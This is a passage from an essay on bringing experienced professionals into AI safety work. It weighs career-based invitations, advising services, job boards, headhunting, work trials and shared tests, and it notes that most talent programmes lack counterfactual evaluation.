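People usually enter the field through fellowships, but most of these suit people in their twenties. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that it is unreasonable to ask an established professional to leave a job and take a large pay cut for a three-month programme with nothing certain afterwards. It recommends inviting people based on their careers. An event called Praxis tried this with champion debaters. The organisers identified them from competition results, gave them some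 reading and held two days of talks, then helped interested debaters apply for jobs and programmes. The essay suggests similar events for physicists and communications staff, followed by grants to cover the change of career and introductions to possible co-founders.

This approach reaches people who would never have applied, and it spares them the long queue. But people win debating titles by being persuasive, and one reader worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to follow the wrong strategy. Grants can also be hard to access. Three professionals in the applicant study had won a career grant or a paid fellowship, and one who had completed the move called the grants obscure and hard for an outsider to navigate.

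Advice is easier to provide on a large scale. Successif, which helps people in mid-career or later move into work on AI risk, had held more than 400 sessions with over 200 professionals when it published *Challenges from career transitions*. Those figures don't show how many people found work. *Consultants for Impact*, a page last edited in August 2024, credits the group of that name with advising more than 500 consultants and helping with over 30 career moves, about one for every 17 people advised.

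High Impact Professionals, which has published more about its results, runs a free six-week course for experienced people who want to do more good through their work. *Applications open for Impact Accelerator Program* reports that by mid-2026, 79 of the 359 participants in the first seven rounds had moved into careers that the organisation considers high-impact. Another 160 were taking steps toward one, for example through skilled volunteering. The 22 per cent success rate is close to that of the 2023 pilot, in which five of about 20 participants changed careers, so the course seems to have grown without becoming much less effective.

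These figures cover every cause that interests effective altruists. The 79 include people who went to the Malaria Consortium and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the organisation does not report how many of them work on AI safety. Six weeks of part-time study also attracts people who already want to move, and some of them would have done so without it.

Matching services have had mixed results. High Impact Professionals also keeps a directory of candidates for employers to search. By late 2024 it knew of 12 people who had found jobs that way, and suspected that others had not reported back. 80,000 Hours reaches many more people through its job board. It surveyed 91 organisations for its *Half-year update* on late 2025 and learned of about 181 new placements. Forty-five organisations gave usable answers about where their best candidates came from, and job board applicants made up about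 20.8 per cent of those candidates. The organisations' median satisfaction was 8 out of 10, although they were receiving more weak applications than in 2024.

About a fifth of top candidates is a substantial share and shows that open advertising can work, but the figures do not separate experienced people from graduates, or AI safety from other causes. 80,000 Hours also runs a headhunting service, which in late 2025 suggested 647 people whom hiring managers had not known about and then contacted. This is probably a better way to reach established professionals, who are used to receiving offers and may not apply for advertised jobs, but the people contacted were not necessarily hired.

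Nobody can yet say how much difference most of these programmes make. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* estimates that at least $70 million has gone into AI safety talent programmes and examines how 17 of them judge their own results. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Programmes that tried to estimate what would have happened without them asked their participants. The audit treats these gaps as understandable, because most of the programmes are small, busy and run by people who have never learned to evaluate one.

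A commenter on *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* argued that the best measure of a programme is where its participants work soon afterwards, not what they publish. That is sensible, but it does not show whether the programme led them to those jobs. A course with more suitable applicants than places could draw lots among those near the cut-off and follow everyone for two years. If 22 per cent of participants changed careers and so did 20 per cent of those who lost the draw, the course would have made very little difference to people near the cut-off. It would have made a large difference if only 5 per cent of those who lost the draw had changed careers.

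### Trials and shared tests

Some employers Teichman interviewed for MATS Research proposed four-week work trials. They thought these would let them assess four or five times as many candidates as longer programmes do, though the candidates would produce less research. Others wanted longer programmes, because three months had proved too short to tell who could work independently. A trial gives an experienced outsider a chance to show good work to an employer who cannot interpret their CV. But few people with a job and a family can take four weeks away, so employers would have to pay properly and let some candidates work part-time or remotely.

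MATS Research also reports a cheaper suggestion, that mentors complete a standard assessment when a fellow leaves. The assessment would cover research judgement, speed, communication and independence, so that employers could compare people from different programmes. It would do little to help someone who has never had a mentor in the field, unless former employers could fill in a similar form.

One professional in the applicant study recommended copying the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former scheme for bringing graduates into the US government. Graduates in any subject took one national test of writing, analysis and communication. Those who passed could apply to every federal agency, and then had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety has no single employer to run such a scheme, but several organisations could agree on a common test for operations or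 programme management and accept one another's results, so that applicants would take it only once.
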